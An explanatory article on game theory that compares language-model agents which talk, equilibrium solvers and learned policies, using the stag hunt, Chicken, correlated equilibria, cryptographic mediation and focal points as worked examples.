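# When talking helps: natural-language communication compared with computed and learned strategies in games between agents

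## Games, equilibria and the agents being compared

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Economists use it to analyse markets, bargaining and conflict, and computer scientists use it to analyse software agents that trade, negotiate or work together. Each agent needs a strategy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it may face. It can compute a strategy from a written description of the game, or learn one by playing many times and repeating what worked. With large language models, it can also talk to the other agents in ordinary language and try to agree on what each will do. Compared with computing or learning a strategy, talking sometimes leads to better outcomes, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm, depending largely on the game.

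### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) defines a game as a situation in which two or more players' chosen strategies jointly determine their payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed the game below in 1990. It is a version of the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps his post, but any one of them can run off after a passing hare. Both players choose simultaneously, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

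| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Two players who cooperate get 9 each, and two who play safe get 7 each. If one cooperates and the other plays safe, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 8.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to hare falls from 9 to 8. Both hunting hare is another, since a player who switches to stag falls from 7 to 0. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter would gain 7 by switching to hare and the hare hunter would gain 1 by switching to stag. So the game has two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomising), and both players do better in the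 one where they hunt stag. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium gets played when a game has several.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium. Aumann and Thomas Schelling built on this result, according to the Nobel Prize (2005) survey of their work. The proof doesn't show how many equilibria a game has or which one the players will reach. The result also depends on allowing players to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. For any fixed pair of choices, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin.

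Whether a player should hunt stag depends on the probability *p* that its partner will. Hunting stag yields 9*p* on average, and hunting hare yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good when 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 7/8. At exactly 7/8 a player is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 7/8. Crawford sets it aside as irrelevant to how people behave. Game theorists call the stag outcome payoff-dominant because it pays both players more, and the hare outcome risk-dominant because hare is the best reply to a wider range of beliefs about the partner.

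Most of that risk comes from the zero payoff for choosing stag alone. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) ran the game with students in Barcelona for small sums of money. One variant paid a lone stag player the equivalent of 5 instead, which lowers the threshold to 2/3. In the version with the zero, when no messages were allowed, players chose stag 29% of the time. Both players chose stag in 17% of pairings and hare in 60%. Given how often the other players chose stag, hare earned more.

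### What players know and what they can say

Both hunters know every number in the table above and are unsure only of what the other will do, which Crawford calls strategic uncertainty. Players may also have private information, meaning facts that only one of them knows, such as the lowest price a seller would accept or, in the hunt, that one player's bow is broken. Theorists usually assume that everyone knows how likely each private fact is, so that a player can estimate the odds about the other side.

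A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. For a control condition, Charness turned the stag hunt into a social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, by changing two payoffs. He raised the payoff for playing safe against a cooperator from 8 to 12 and set the cooperator's payoff in that case to 1. Playing safe then gives a player more whatever the partner does (12 rather than 9 if the partner cooperates, and 7 rather than 1 if the partner plays safe). The only equilibrium is for both to play safe and get 7 each, although both would get 9 if they cooperated.

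*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tells the two games apart by fixing the partner's action and finding the player's best reply, then doing the same for the partner's other action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is the same both times, so a player can decide without thinking about its partner. In the stag hunt, the best reply changes, so a player needs to know something about its partner, and a message might supply that information.

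The theory of such messages mostly concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs, are not binding and cannot be verified. "I intend to hunt the stag" is cheap talk if the speaker remains free to chase the hare. A seller's claim that another buyer is waiting is also cheap talk. An offer that becomes binding when the other side accepts it is a move in the game, even if it is written as a sentence. Language models that bargain with each other often put a binding price in the middle of a paragraph of non-binding argument.

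Cheap talk can still matter a great deal. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that words have no direct effect on payoffs but that listeners respond to them, and the responses do have an effect. A speaker who misleads a partner may get a bad decision from that partner and suffer for it. Yet nothing forces the listener to respond. Any game with a cheap-talk stage also has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and are ignored. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well make noises, and if the speaker makes noises, the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and have no reason to lie. It is consistent with rationality all the same, so adding a message channel never guarantees an improvement. (Aumann had a more specific doubt, about whether a stated intention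 to hunt stag is credible in his own game.)

### How each agent arrives at a strategy

Crawford gives two possible reasons to expect players to be in equilibrium. They may have learned from experience with similar games, or they may reason their way to consistent beliefs about each other. Learned policies rely on experience, and solvers carry out the calculation that unaided reasoning would have to perform. Talking before a game does not provide a third reason by itself. Crawford reports Joseph Farrell's 1988 result that such talk guarantees equilibrium in the game only if one already assumes equilibrium in the whole interaction, including the conversation.

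A solver is an algorithm that computes an equilibrium from a written description of the game that lists the players, their possible moves, the payoffs, and who knows what when. For the stag hunt, it can check the four cells of the payoff table. Larger games need more sophisticated methods. One common family starts with some strategy for each player. At every decision point, the algorithm calculates how much more each available action would have earned than the current strategy and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the largest totals and repeats the process, many thousands of times if necessary. The output is the average of the strategies used over all the rounds.

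In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee is weaker in other games, where the procedure converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint moves under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move instead. The paper's method trains a neural network to predict the next round's hindsight gains. The training objective penalises dependence between the players' moves, which pushes the result towards a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game in table form is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. A solver given the wrong payoffs will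 compute an equilibrium of a different game.

A learned policy is a strategy obtained by reinforcement learning. The agent needs no description of the game. It acts repeatedly and becomes more likely to choose actions that were well rewarded. Against a partner that never changes, this is ordinary single-agent learning. When both sides learn at once, each one's improvement changes the problem the other faces, and the starting point can decide where they end up. Suppose two learners begin the stag hunt by choosing at random. With *p* at one half, stag yields 4.5 on average and hare yields 7.5, so both drift towards hare. As they do, stag's average payoff falls further, and they settle on hare with 7 each. Garrido-Merchán lists this among the known failures of noisy independent learning, which tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the higher payoff.

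Reinforcement learning has produced strong bargainers in settings with well-defined moves and visible rewards. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reviews the automated negotiators that came before language models, all of which worked in structured environments without language. One system, which exchanged only numbers, learned from historical transactions in eBay's "Best Offer" procedure and did better than human buyers by opening with more aggressive offers and bargaining for longer.

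A language agent uses a large language model to choose its moves and, if it has a channel, to write its messages. The model receives the rules and the history so far as text and writes the next move or message. Nobody has computed its strategy for the game, and it may never have played the game before. Its behaviour comes from the human writing it was trained on, later training, the instructions in the prompt, and any reasoning it writes out before answering. With a channel, it can give reasons for a price, which the eBay system could not do.

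The routes overlap. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained directly by reinforcement learning to bargain, so it is both a language agent and a learned policy. Other designers use a planner or solver for strategy and a language model for communication. A comparison between "language" and "learning" therefore has to specify what each agent contains.

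### What counts as a better outcome

In the stag hunt, 9 each is clearly better than 7 each. Bargaining rarely has such a clear best outcome. Suppose two players can agree on any of three deals, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Deal | Payoffs | Total payoff | Nash welfare (product) | Worse-off player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3 | **15** | 36 | 3 |
| Y | 9, 5 | 14 | **45** | 5 |
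| Z | 7, 6 | 13 | 42 | **6** |

X has the highest total payoff. Joint efficiency is a deal's total payoff divided by the highest possible total, which is 14/15, or 93%, for Y. Y ranks highest on Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains instead of adding them and so gives lopsided deals lower scores. Z ranks highest on a fairness standard that counts only the worse-off player's result. These measures reflect different valid views of what a good deal is, so researchers who report only one are adopting its view.

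Nash welfare multiplies the players' gains over their outside options, which are what they receive if no deal is made. If the second player has an outside option of 4, the ranking changes: X is no longer acceptable to that player, Y scores 9 × 1 = 9, and Z scores 7 × 2 = 14.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language agents with a computed equilibrium on how often they agree, how many rounds they take, and what share of the possible gains they realise, both before and after discounting for delay. If each round of delay removes 5% of the remaining value, a pair that finds the best possible deal in round ten keeps about 63% of the possible gains, less than a pair that agrees at once to a deal worth 80% of them.

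All of these measures score an outcome, but others, such as regret, score an agent. Regret is how much a player loses by using a given strategy instead of its equilibrium strategy when the other players play the equilibrium. It depends on which equilibrium is used. Measured against the stag equilibrium, a player that always hunts hare has a regret of 1, because it gets 8 instead of 9, and a player that always hunts stag has a regret of 0. Measured against the hare equilibrium, the stag hunter's regret is 7 and the hare hunter's is 0.

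Robustness to exploitation is how well an agent does against a self-interested partner. The prisoner's dilemma above shows that an agent can do well on total payoff and still be easy to exploit. An agent that always cooperates earns a joint total of 18 with a copy of itself, the highest available, but gets only 1 against a partner that defects. An agent that always defects earns a joint total of only 14 with its copy, but never gets less than 7 itself. A tournament that paired agents only with their own copies would therefore rank the cooperator first, even though it would do very badly in an open market where partners could exploit it.

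In practice, the disagreement can be milder. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores training methods by regret, by average score against a uniform mix of the other methods, and by a product of payoffs similar to Nash welfare. The rankings by regret and by average score tended to be similar but not identical, and regret better indicated which methods were most robust.

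The measures so far include only the players' payoffs. The stag hunters could instead be two shops, with "stag" meaning keeping prices high. If both do this, they earn 9 each instead of 7, a joint gain of 4. If their customers pay 10 more as a result, the shops and customers together are 6 worse off. A competition authority would want to prevent this coordination, but the harm to customers would not appear in a report of higher joint efficiency.

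### Separating the talk from the talker

Suppose, using invented figures, that a language agent that can send messages reaches 80% joint efficiency in some game and a silent learned policy reaches 60%. The messages may not explain the whole 20-point gap, because the agents differ in other ways. The language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, very likely including discussions of the stag hunt, and it can reason at length before it moves. It may also have learned human norms, such as splitting things evenly or returning a favour, that help two copies coordinate without messages. An experimenter needs four conditions to separate these influences.

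| Joint efficiency | No message channel | Message channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 76% | 80% |
| **Learned policy** | 60% | 70% |

Within each row of the table, the communication channel adds 4 points to the language model's score and 10 to the learned policy's. The language model with the channel scores 20 points more than the learned policy without it, and 16 of those points remain when neither agent can communicate. A solver's score can be reported alongside the table as a benchmark, since it shows what equilibrium play would have achieved.

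Experiments with people have long included a baseline without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran two versions of the stag hunt, one with the same 7/8 threshold as Aumann's, each with and without messages. Their 160 subjects played ten rounds, each against a new partner. In the sessions with messages, subjects first filled in the blank in "I intend to choose ___", with a reminder that they were free to choose otherwise. Without messages, behaviour in the two games was statistically indistinguishable. If behaviour differs between the games once people can send messages, the payoffs alone are therefore not responsible.

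With artificial agents, the four cells are harder to separate cleanly. A language model without a channel can still reason privately in words, so removing the channel tests the effect of sending messages, not of verbal reasoning. Adding a channel also gives the model more text to write before it acts, so a careful control would let it write just as much without delivering any of it. In the other row, a learned policy's messages start out as arbitrary symbols. Farrell and Rabin observe that "swordfish" could mean high ability and "sauerkraut" low ability if both sides understood the code, but learners have to develop such a code through play, whereas language models begin with English. Agents can also learn about a partner by watching what it does, and after a hundred rounds of this, messages may add little. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, the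 stag hunt and chicken, compared cheap talk with letting players see what their partner did in the previous round, and found that which helped more depended on the game.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tests language models. Pairs of models divided a limited supply, either after several turns of conversation or without communicating. In the competitive setting, conversation raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, averaged across models, and the share of rounds that reached the best possible joint result rose from 7.5% to 33.0%. The same models played in both conditions, so pretraining and human norms cannot explain the gain. Some of it may still come from the extra text the models wrote, and a trained policy that never sent a message might have outperformed the models in both conditions.

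*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) instead varies the kind of agent, with people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents playing the same bargaining game under identical conditions. No group averaged more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. People and the GPT-4o agents had similar results but traded very differently, so similar scores are weak evidence that two kinds of agent would respond the same way to being able to exchange messages.

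## The argument that talk adds nothing to a solved game

Suppose both stag hunters give the payoff table to the same program. The program returns "hunt stag", and each hunter knows that the other has the same answer. They get 9 each without exchanging a word, and a conversation beforehand could not have improved on that. The general case against talk extends this example to any game that meets four premises:

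1. Whoever computes the plan knows the whole game, including any fact that would otherwise be private to one player.
2. The computation finds a good equilibrium in a practical amount of time.
3. All the players play their parts in the same equilibrium.
4. Each player keeps to its part when the time comes to move.

If all four hold, talking adds nothing. The plan already accounts for any facts the players could share, and they don't need to agree on an equilibrium, promise to stick to it, or search together for a better plan.

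Real games often violate these premises. Usually only the seller knows the lowest price it would accept, and talk can make a large difference in games with this kind of private information. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as one planner's problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions the separate agents will each pick. In the prisoner's dilemma, a plan for both players to cooperate fails because each would gain by abandoning it.

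Even when all four premises hold, the argument has a gap, because "a good equilibrium" is ambiguous about whether the game includes messages. Adding a message channel changes the game and may create equilibria that don't exist without it. A planner who searches only the Nash equilibria of the game without messages could miss a better equilibrium.

### What a message channel does to the set of equilibria

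Adding messages never removes an equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium of the silent game has a babbling version, in which the players ignore whatever they hear and play as before. No player gains by changing its move alone, since the moves were already an equilibrium. This holds for any payoffs and any length of conversation. In the stag hunt, two players can talk first and still both hunt hare for 7 each, each making the best choice given what the other does.

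Allowing messages can therefore add equilibria but not remove any, so the best equilibrium is at least as good as it was without messages and the worst is at least as bad. How much the set grows depends on the number of players and whether they can learn things that the others do not hear.

### Chicken with a mediator

The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other by driving on. Each prefers to dare if the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash.

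| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and one mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving yields 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q* and daring yields 7*q*. These are equal at *q* = 2/3, where either move is worth 14/3, or about 4.67. The drivers would do better if both always swerved and got 6 each, but that is not an equilibrium, since either one could get 7 by daring.

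The game can also include a mediator, a trusted third party that draws one of the four outcomes from a lottery known to both drivers and privately tells each one what to do. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if each driver, knowing only their own instruction, wants to follow it. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 and in 1987 connected it to the assumption that players are rational and start from the same beliefs.

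Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the lottery assigns to move *a* for player 1 and move *b* for player 2, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be player 1's payoff. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if, for every move *a* that player 1 might be told to make and every alternative *a′*, the sum over *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a′*, *b*)] is at least zero, and the matching condition holds for player 2. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two moves are drawn independently.

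These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the best lottery. In Chicken, let *w* be the probability that both swerve, *x* that only player 1 dares, *y* that only player 2 dares, and *z* that both dare.

- Player 1, on hearing "swerve", gets 6*w* + 2*y* by obeying and 7*w* by daring instead (both scaled by the probability of that instruction). It obeys if 2*y* ≥ *w*. By symmetry, player 2 obeys if 2*x* ≥ *w*.
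- Player 1, on hearing "dare", gets 7*x* by obeying and 6*x* + 2*z* by swerving. It obeys if *x* ≥ 2*z*, and player 2 obeys if *y* ≥ 2*z*.

The players' total payoff is 12*w* + 9*x* + 9*y*. Crashes add nothing to it, so *z* should be 0. Adding the two conditions for "swerve" gives *w* ≤ *x* + *y*, and since the probabilities sum to 1, *w* can be at most 1/2. The total is highest at that limit, because *w* is multiplied by 12 and the probabilities of the lopsided outcomes, *x* and *y*, by only 9. The solution is *w* = 1/2 and *x* = *y* = 1/4, which gives each player 5.25.

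| Way of choosing | Both swerve | Only player 1 dares | Only player 2 dares | Both dare | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin toss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | **5.25** |
| Worst correlated equilibrium | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.60 |

The lottery works because each driver sees only its own instruction. A driver told to swerve believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3 and dare with probability 1/3, so it expects to gain nothing by daring. If it could see both instructions, it would dare whenever the other was about to swerve, and the plan would fail.

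In the last row of the table, the mediator sometimes gives instructions that make both drivers crash, and they still have no reason to disobey. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, use slightly different payoffs to make the same point, that a mediator expands the set of equilibria to include worse outcomes as well as better ones.

In games with private information, a mediator needs to hear from the players as well as advise them. Françoise Forges defined communication equilibrium for such games in 1986, and Roger Myerson related mediated play to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to a good outcome. Each player sends the mediator a report, which may be false. The mediator remembers all the reports and privately recommends a move to each player. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form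 Games*, define a communication equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game with such a mediator added. Their examples include a marketplace that helps two parties agree on a price without knowing in advance what either would accept. The revelation principle simplifies the search for equilibria because it shows that any outcome a mediator can achieve can also be achieved with a mediator to whom players report honestly and whose recommendations they follow. In a one-shot game without private information, the players have nothing to report, so communication equilibrium reduces to correlated equilibrium.

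### Why two players cannot talk their way to 5.25

Without a mediator, two rational drivers who understand every message cannot run the lottery themselves by talking. Both have heard the whole conversation when it ends, so neither knows anything about the draw that the other doesn't. Each then chooses a move independently, and the two choices must form a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, or at least one driver would want to change. Different conversations can end in different Nash equilibria, so the expected payoffs are always a weighted average of Nash payoffs (a point in their "convex hull").

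In this version of Chicken, open conversation can therefore add almost nothing. The Nash equilibria have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, so talking openly cannot raise the average total above 9.33, which two silent players already get from the mixed equilibrium. The best lottery has a total of 10.5. Open conversation can help more when the payoffs are different. In the version Dodis and Rabin use, each player gets 4 if both swerve, and if only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The mixed equilibrium then gives each player an average of 2.5, tossing a coin to decide who dares gives 3, and the best correlated equilibrium gives 3⅓. Open conversation can thus achieve more than half of the possible improvement, provided the players can toss a fair coin.

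Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, explain when two players can generate a fair coin toss by exchanging messages. If messages are simultaneous, each player sends a random bit, and they read "same" as heads and "different" as tails. Neither can bias the result, because one honest random bit is enough to make it fair. If they speak in turn, the last speaker can choose its bit after seeing the other's. Wang and colleagues prove that, with turn-taking alone, the players can securely produce only moves that are independent of each other. They also use a characterisation by Aumann and Hart to show that any payoffs two rational, fully informed players can reach by talking in turn are no better than some Nash equilibrium payoffs available without talking. Two language agents in an ordinary dialogue also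 take turns. A shared random seed, installed in advance, would give them a public coin without any dialogue.

The impossibility result depends on the players understanding each other perfectly. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) studies public conversation between players who are limited in which messages they can produce or understand, and in what they know about each other's limits. Under certain conditions, a few rounds of such talk can produce correlated equilibria that are not averages of Nash equilibria, and in Chicken it can produce all of them. This is probably because a message everyone hears but not everyone understands leaves the players with different information, as a mediator's private instructions do. The result shows that such outcomes are possible for idealised players. An experiment would be needed to show whether misunderstandings between actual agents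 ever help in this way, and most presumably don't.

### Replacing the mediator

Two software agents can use a server with a random number generator as their mediator if both trust it. If they don't, they can replace it with a cryptographic protocol. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, prove that two players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before the game, as long as neither has enough computing power to break the encryption and standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

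For Chicken, the players start with a public list of four pairs of moves: (swerve, swerve) twice, (swerve, dare) once and (dare, swerve) once. Drawing a pair at random gives exactly the best lottery. The task is to draw the pair so that each player learns only its own move.

1. One player, the preparer, shuffles the list, encrypts both halves of every pair and sends the result to the other player, the chooser. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the chooser that the preparer encrypted the right list without disclosing the order.
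2. The chooser picks one pair. It re-randomises the encryption of the preparer's half, so that the preparer cannot recognise which entry it came from, and sends that half back with a proof that it came from the list.
3. The preparer decrypts it and reads its own move. It then reveals the second halves of all four pairs in their shuffled order, along with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
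4. The chooser looks up the second half of the pair it picked, checks it against the encrypted version and reads its own move.

The chooser never sees the first halves unencrypted, and the preparer never learns which pair the chooser took. The exchange needs five messages.

A dishonest player might stop the exchange halfway. The preparer reads its move first, and if that move is "swerve", its expected payoff falls from 5.25 to 4.67. If the chooser responds to an interruption by swerving three-quarters of the time, as often as it would have under the plan, the preparer can dare and expect 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. It would then stop the exchange every time it drew "swerve". Dodis and Rabin describe this temptation with their own payoffs. The remedy is for the honest player to hold the cheat to its minimax payoff, the lowest the honest player can force on it. In Chicken the honest player does this by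 daring, which leaves the cheat with at most 2, less than the 4.67 it expects from finishing the exchange.

In Chicken this threat is believable, since daring is the honest player's best move if it expects the cheat to swerve. In other games, punishing the cheat may also greatly reduce the punisher's own payoff. Nash equilibrium permits such empty threats, which Dodis and colleagues regard as a weakness of the concept. Dodis and Rabin suggest punishing with whichever Nash equilibrium is worst for the cheat, though this covers slightly fewer correlated equilibria. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) sets a stricter standard, under which players must still want to follow their strategies as the protocol unfolds. Its protocol meets that standard for mixtures of Nash equilibria that no other such mixture beats for both players. The 5.25 lottery is not one of these mixtures.

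Additional players can take the place of cryptography because some of them can exchange messages that others do not hear. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four players, only two of whom play the game itself, can do the mediator's job. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives a general threshold. With *n* players, of whom up to *k* may collude and up to *t* may behave arbitrarily, talk can replace the mediator if *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. If no players collude or behave arbitrarily (*k* = 1, *t* = 0), the minimum is four, as in Bárány's result. If one player may behave arbitrarily, the minimum is seven. With cryptography and a trusted system for distributing public keys, *n* > *k* + *t* is enough for talk to approximate the mediator closely, so the simplest case again needs only two players.

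Most of these constructions draw uniformly from a finite list, so they can produce only probabilities that are fractions. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme for five or more players that also handles irrational probabilities. Three players encrypt the recommendations, and two others draw the random numbers and deliver the results. This makes little practical difference, since fractions can approximate any probability as closely as needed.

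None of this requires natural language, because the messages are ciphertexts and random numbers. They raise payoffs by hiding information from the players, whereas people usually talk to share it. Dodis and colleagues also note that no protocol can secure a payoff of 6 for each player in Chicken, because both would want to switch to daring just before they moved. The argument against talk therefore still holds if it is amended so that the planner searches the correlated or communication equilibria and supplies the mediator as part of the plan.

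### How hard it is to find a good equilibrium

The argument assumes that a computation can find a good equilibrium, which is reasonable for a two-by-two game but doubtful for a large one. No fast algorithm is known for finding even one Nash equilibrium, and finding the best one is harder still. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that this second problem is NP-hard, even with two players. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. Conitzer and Sandholm later showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium with close to the best total payoff unless every problem in that class has a fast solution, which most computer scientists think is unlikely.

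Two agents in conversation are also computing, so the hardness of finding the best Nash equilibrium limits talk as much as it limits solvers. If a pair of language models could reliably reach that equilibrium in any game after a reasonably short discussion, running both models on one machine would be a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Talk might still do better on the games that arise in practice, for instance because the models recognise a familiar situation, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

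The difficulty also applies to learning. Garrido-Merchán lists results that rule out general convergence to Nash equilibrium for "uncoupled" learners, which adjust without using the other players' payoffs. He also notes that self-play with low-regret learning rules is often said to reach correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player might want to disobey its instruction after hearing it.

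The best correlated equilibrium is much easier to find if the game is small enough to write out as a table. The linear program has one variable for each joint move and one condition for each alternative to each move a player might be recommended. Two players with 100 moves each need 10,000 variables and 19,800 conditions, which ordinary software can handle. But fifty players with two moves each would need 2⁵⁰ variables, about a million billion. Such a game can still have a short description, for example if each player's payoff depends only on what a few neighbours do. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 that, for many types of compactly described game, finding some correlated equilibrium is feasible but finding the best one is NP-hard.

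In sequential games, where players move in turn and learn things along the way, allowing players to report to the mediator, and to lie to it, makes the best equilibrium easier to compute. Zhang and Sandholm report that finding the best equilibrium in these games is NP-hard for the usual forms of correlated equilibrium. But they give an algorithm that finds the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

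They trace the difference to memory. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator remembers every message from every player. The correlated versions correspond to a mediator who advises each player without remembering its dealings with the others. A short list of linear conditions can describe everything a decision-maker with perfect memory could do, but in general no such list is available for a forgetful one. The algorithm treats the mediator as an extra player. It fixes the other players' strategies as "report honestly and obey", then looks for the mediator strategy that maximises some goal, such as total payoff, while ensuring that no player gains by lying or disobeying. Because only the mediator's strategy and one player's possible deviation vary at a time, the problem can be converted into a single linear program.

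The program is smaller if players can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because they have to produce documents. Its size is then almost proportional to that of the game. The best achievable outcome is also at least as good, because fewer plans are ruled out when players have fewer ways to cheat. Zhang and Sandholm tested their algorithms on standard two-player games. In battleship and a smuggling game called sheriff, solving the version without lying took about as long as computing the best correlated equilibrium. Theory would predict this, because the best correlated equilibrium also takes only polynomial time to compute in two-player games without chance events.

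These guarantees are relative to the size of the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. A negotiation with ten offers and 100 possible prices for each has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences, even without any explanatory messages. To apply the algorithm, a designer would first have to shrink the game, perhaps by allowing fewer prices or rounds, and the computed plan would be optimal only for the smaller game.

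## Choosing among several equilibria

Even after a solver computes every equilibrium of a game, the players may not know which one to play. If a game has two equally good equilibria, two agents that each run their own solver may pick different ones and end up in neither. The argument against talk assumes that all the players follow the same equilibrium, and that assumption can fail here even when every computation is correct. People usually solve this problem by talking to each other, and in some games a single sentence is enough. It may not be enough when the players prefer different equilibria, or when one of them has a reason to mislead the other about its plans.

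### Focal points and plain announcements

Farrell and Rabin give the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and are about to drive off in separate cars. The town has three equally good eateries and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good eatery and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, each gets 0, except that whoever is at the station gets −2.

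Meeting at any one of the eateries is an equilibrium. Choosing the highest total payoff rules out the station but leaves the other three tied. If both pick one of those three at random, they meet a third of the time and get 1 on average.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people solve such problems without talking. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out for some reason other than its payoff. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon. In another of his informal trials, two people each had to claim part of $100 and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

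Some focal points are much weaker. When Schelling asked pairs to name the same side of a coin, 16 of the 22 people in one role said heads, as did 15 of the 22 in the other. Random pairs drawn from those answers would match 58% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

A focal point can also be a bad place to meet. If the station is the landmark that comes to mind, Susan and Roberto will meet there and get 1 each, no more than they would average by guessing among the good eateries. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" before she leaves, they get 3 each. Farrell and Rabin are surprised that economists pay so much attention to silent coordination, since people with this kind of problem can usually talk. Two software designers can get the same result with a fixed rule, such as taking the first of the tied options in alphabetical order, if both adopt it.

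### When to believe an announcement

Susan's announcement does not lower her payoff or bind her, so Roberto needs a reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to do what she said when she thinks the listener believes her, which means that her announced action and his best reply form a Nash equilibrium. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

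"I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests. If Susan thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and wants to be there. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2. Farrell and Rabin show that if both players know that listeners believe such messages, they get 3 each in every equilibrium where they act rationally at each step. This condition rules out the babbling equilibrium.

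| Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm off to Eatery 2" | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm going to the opera" (Battle of the Sexes) | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll hunt stag" (Aumann's stag hunt) | Yes | No |
| "I'll cooperate" (prisoner's dilemma) | No | No |

### Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to spend the evening together, but Pat would rather go to the opera and Chris to a prize fight.

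| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose they cannot talk and nothing singles out either of them to decide. They are in the same position, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite with the same probability *q*. Pat's expected payoff is 2(1 − *q*) from the opera and *q* from the fight. These are equal at *q* = 2/3, where each player's expected payoff is 2/3 and they end up together only 4/9 of the time.

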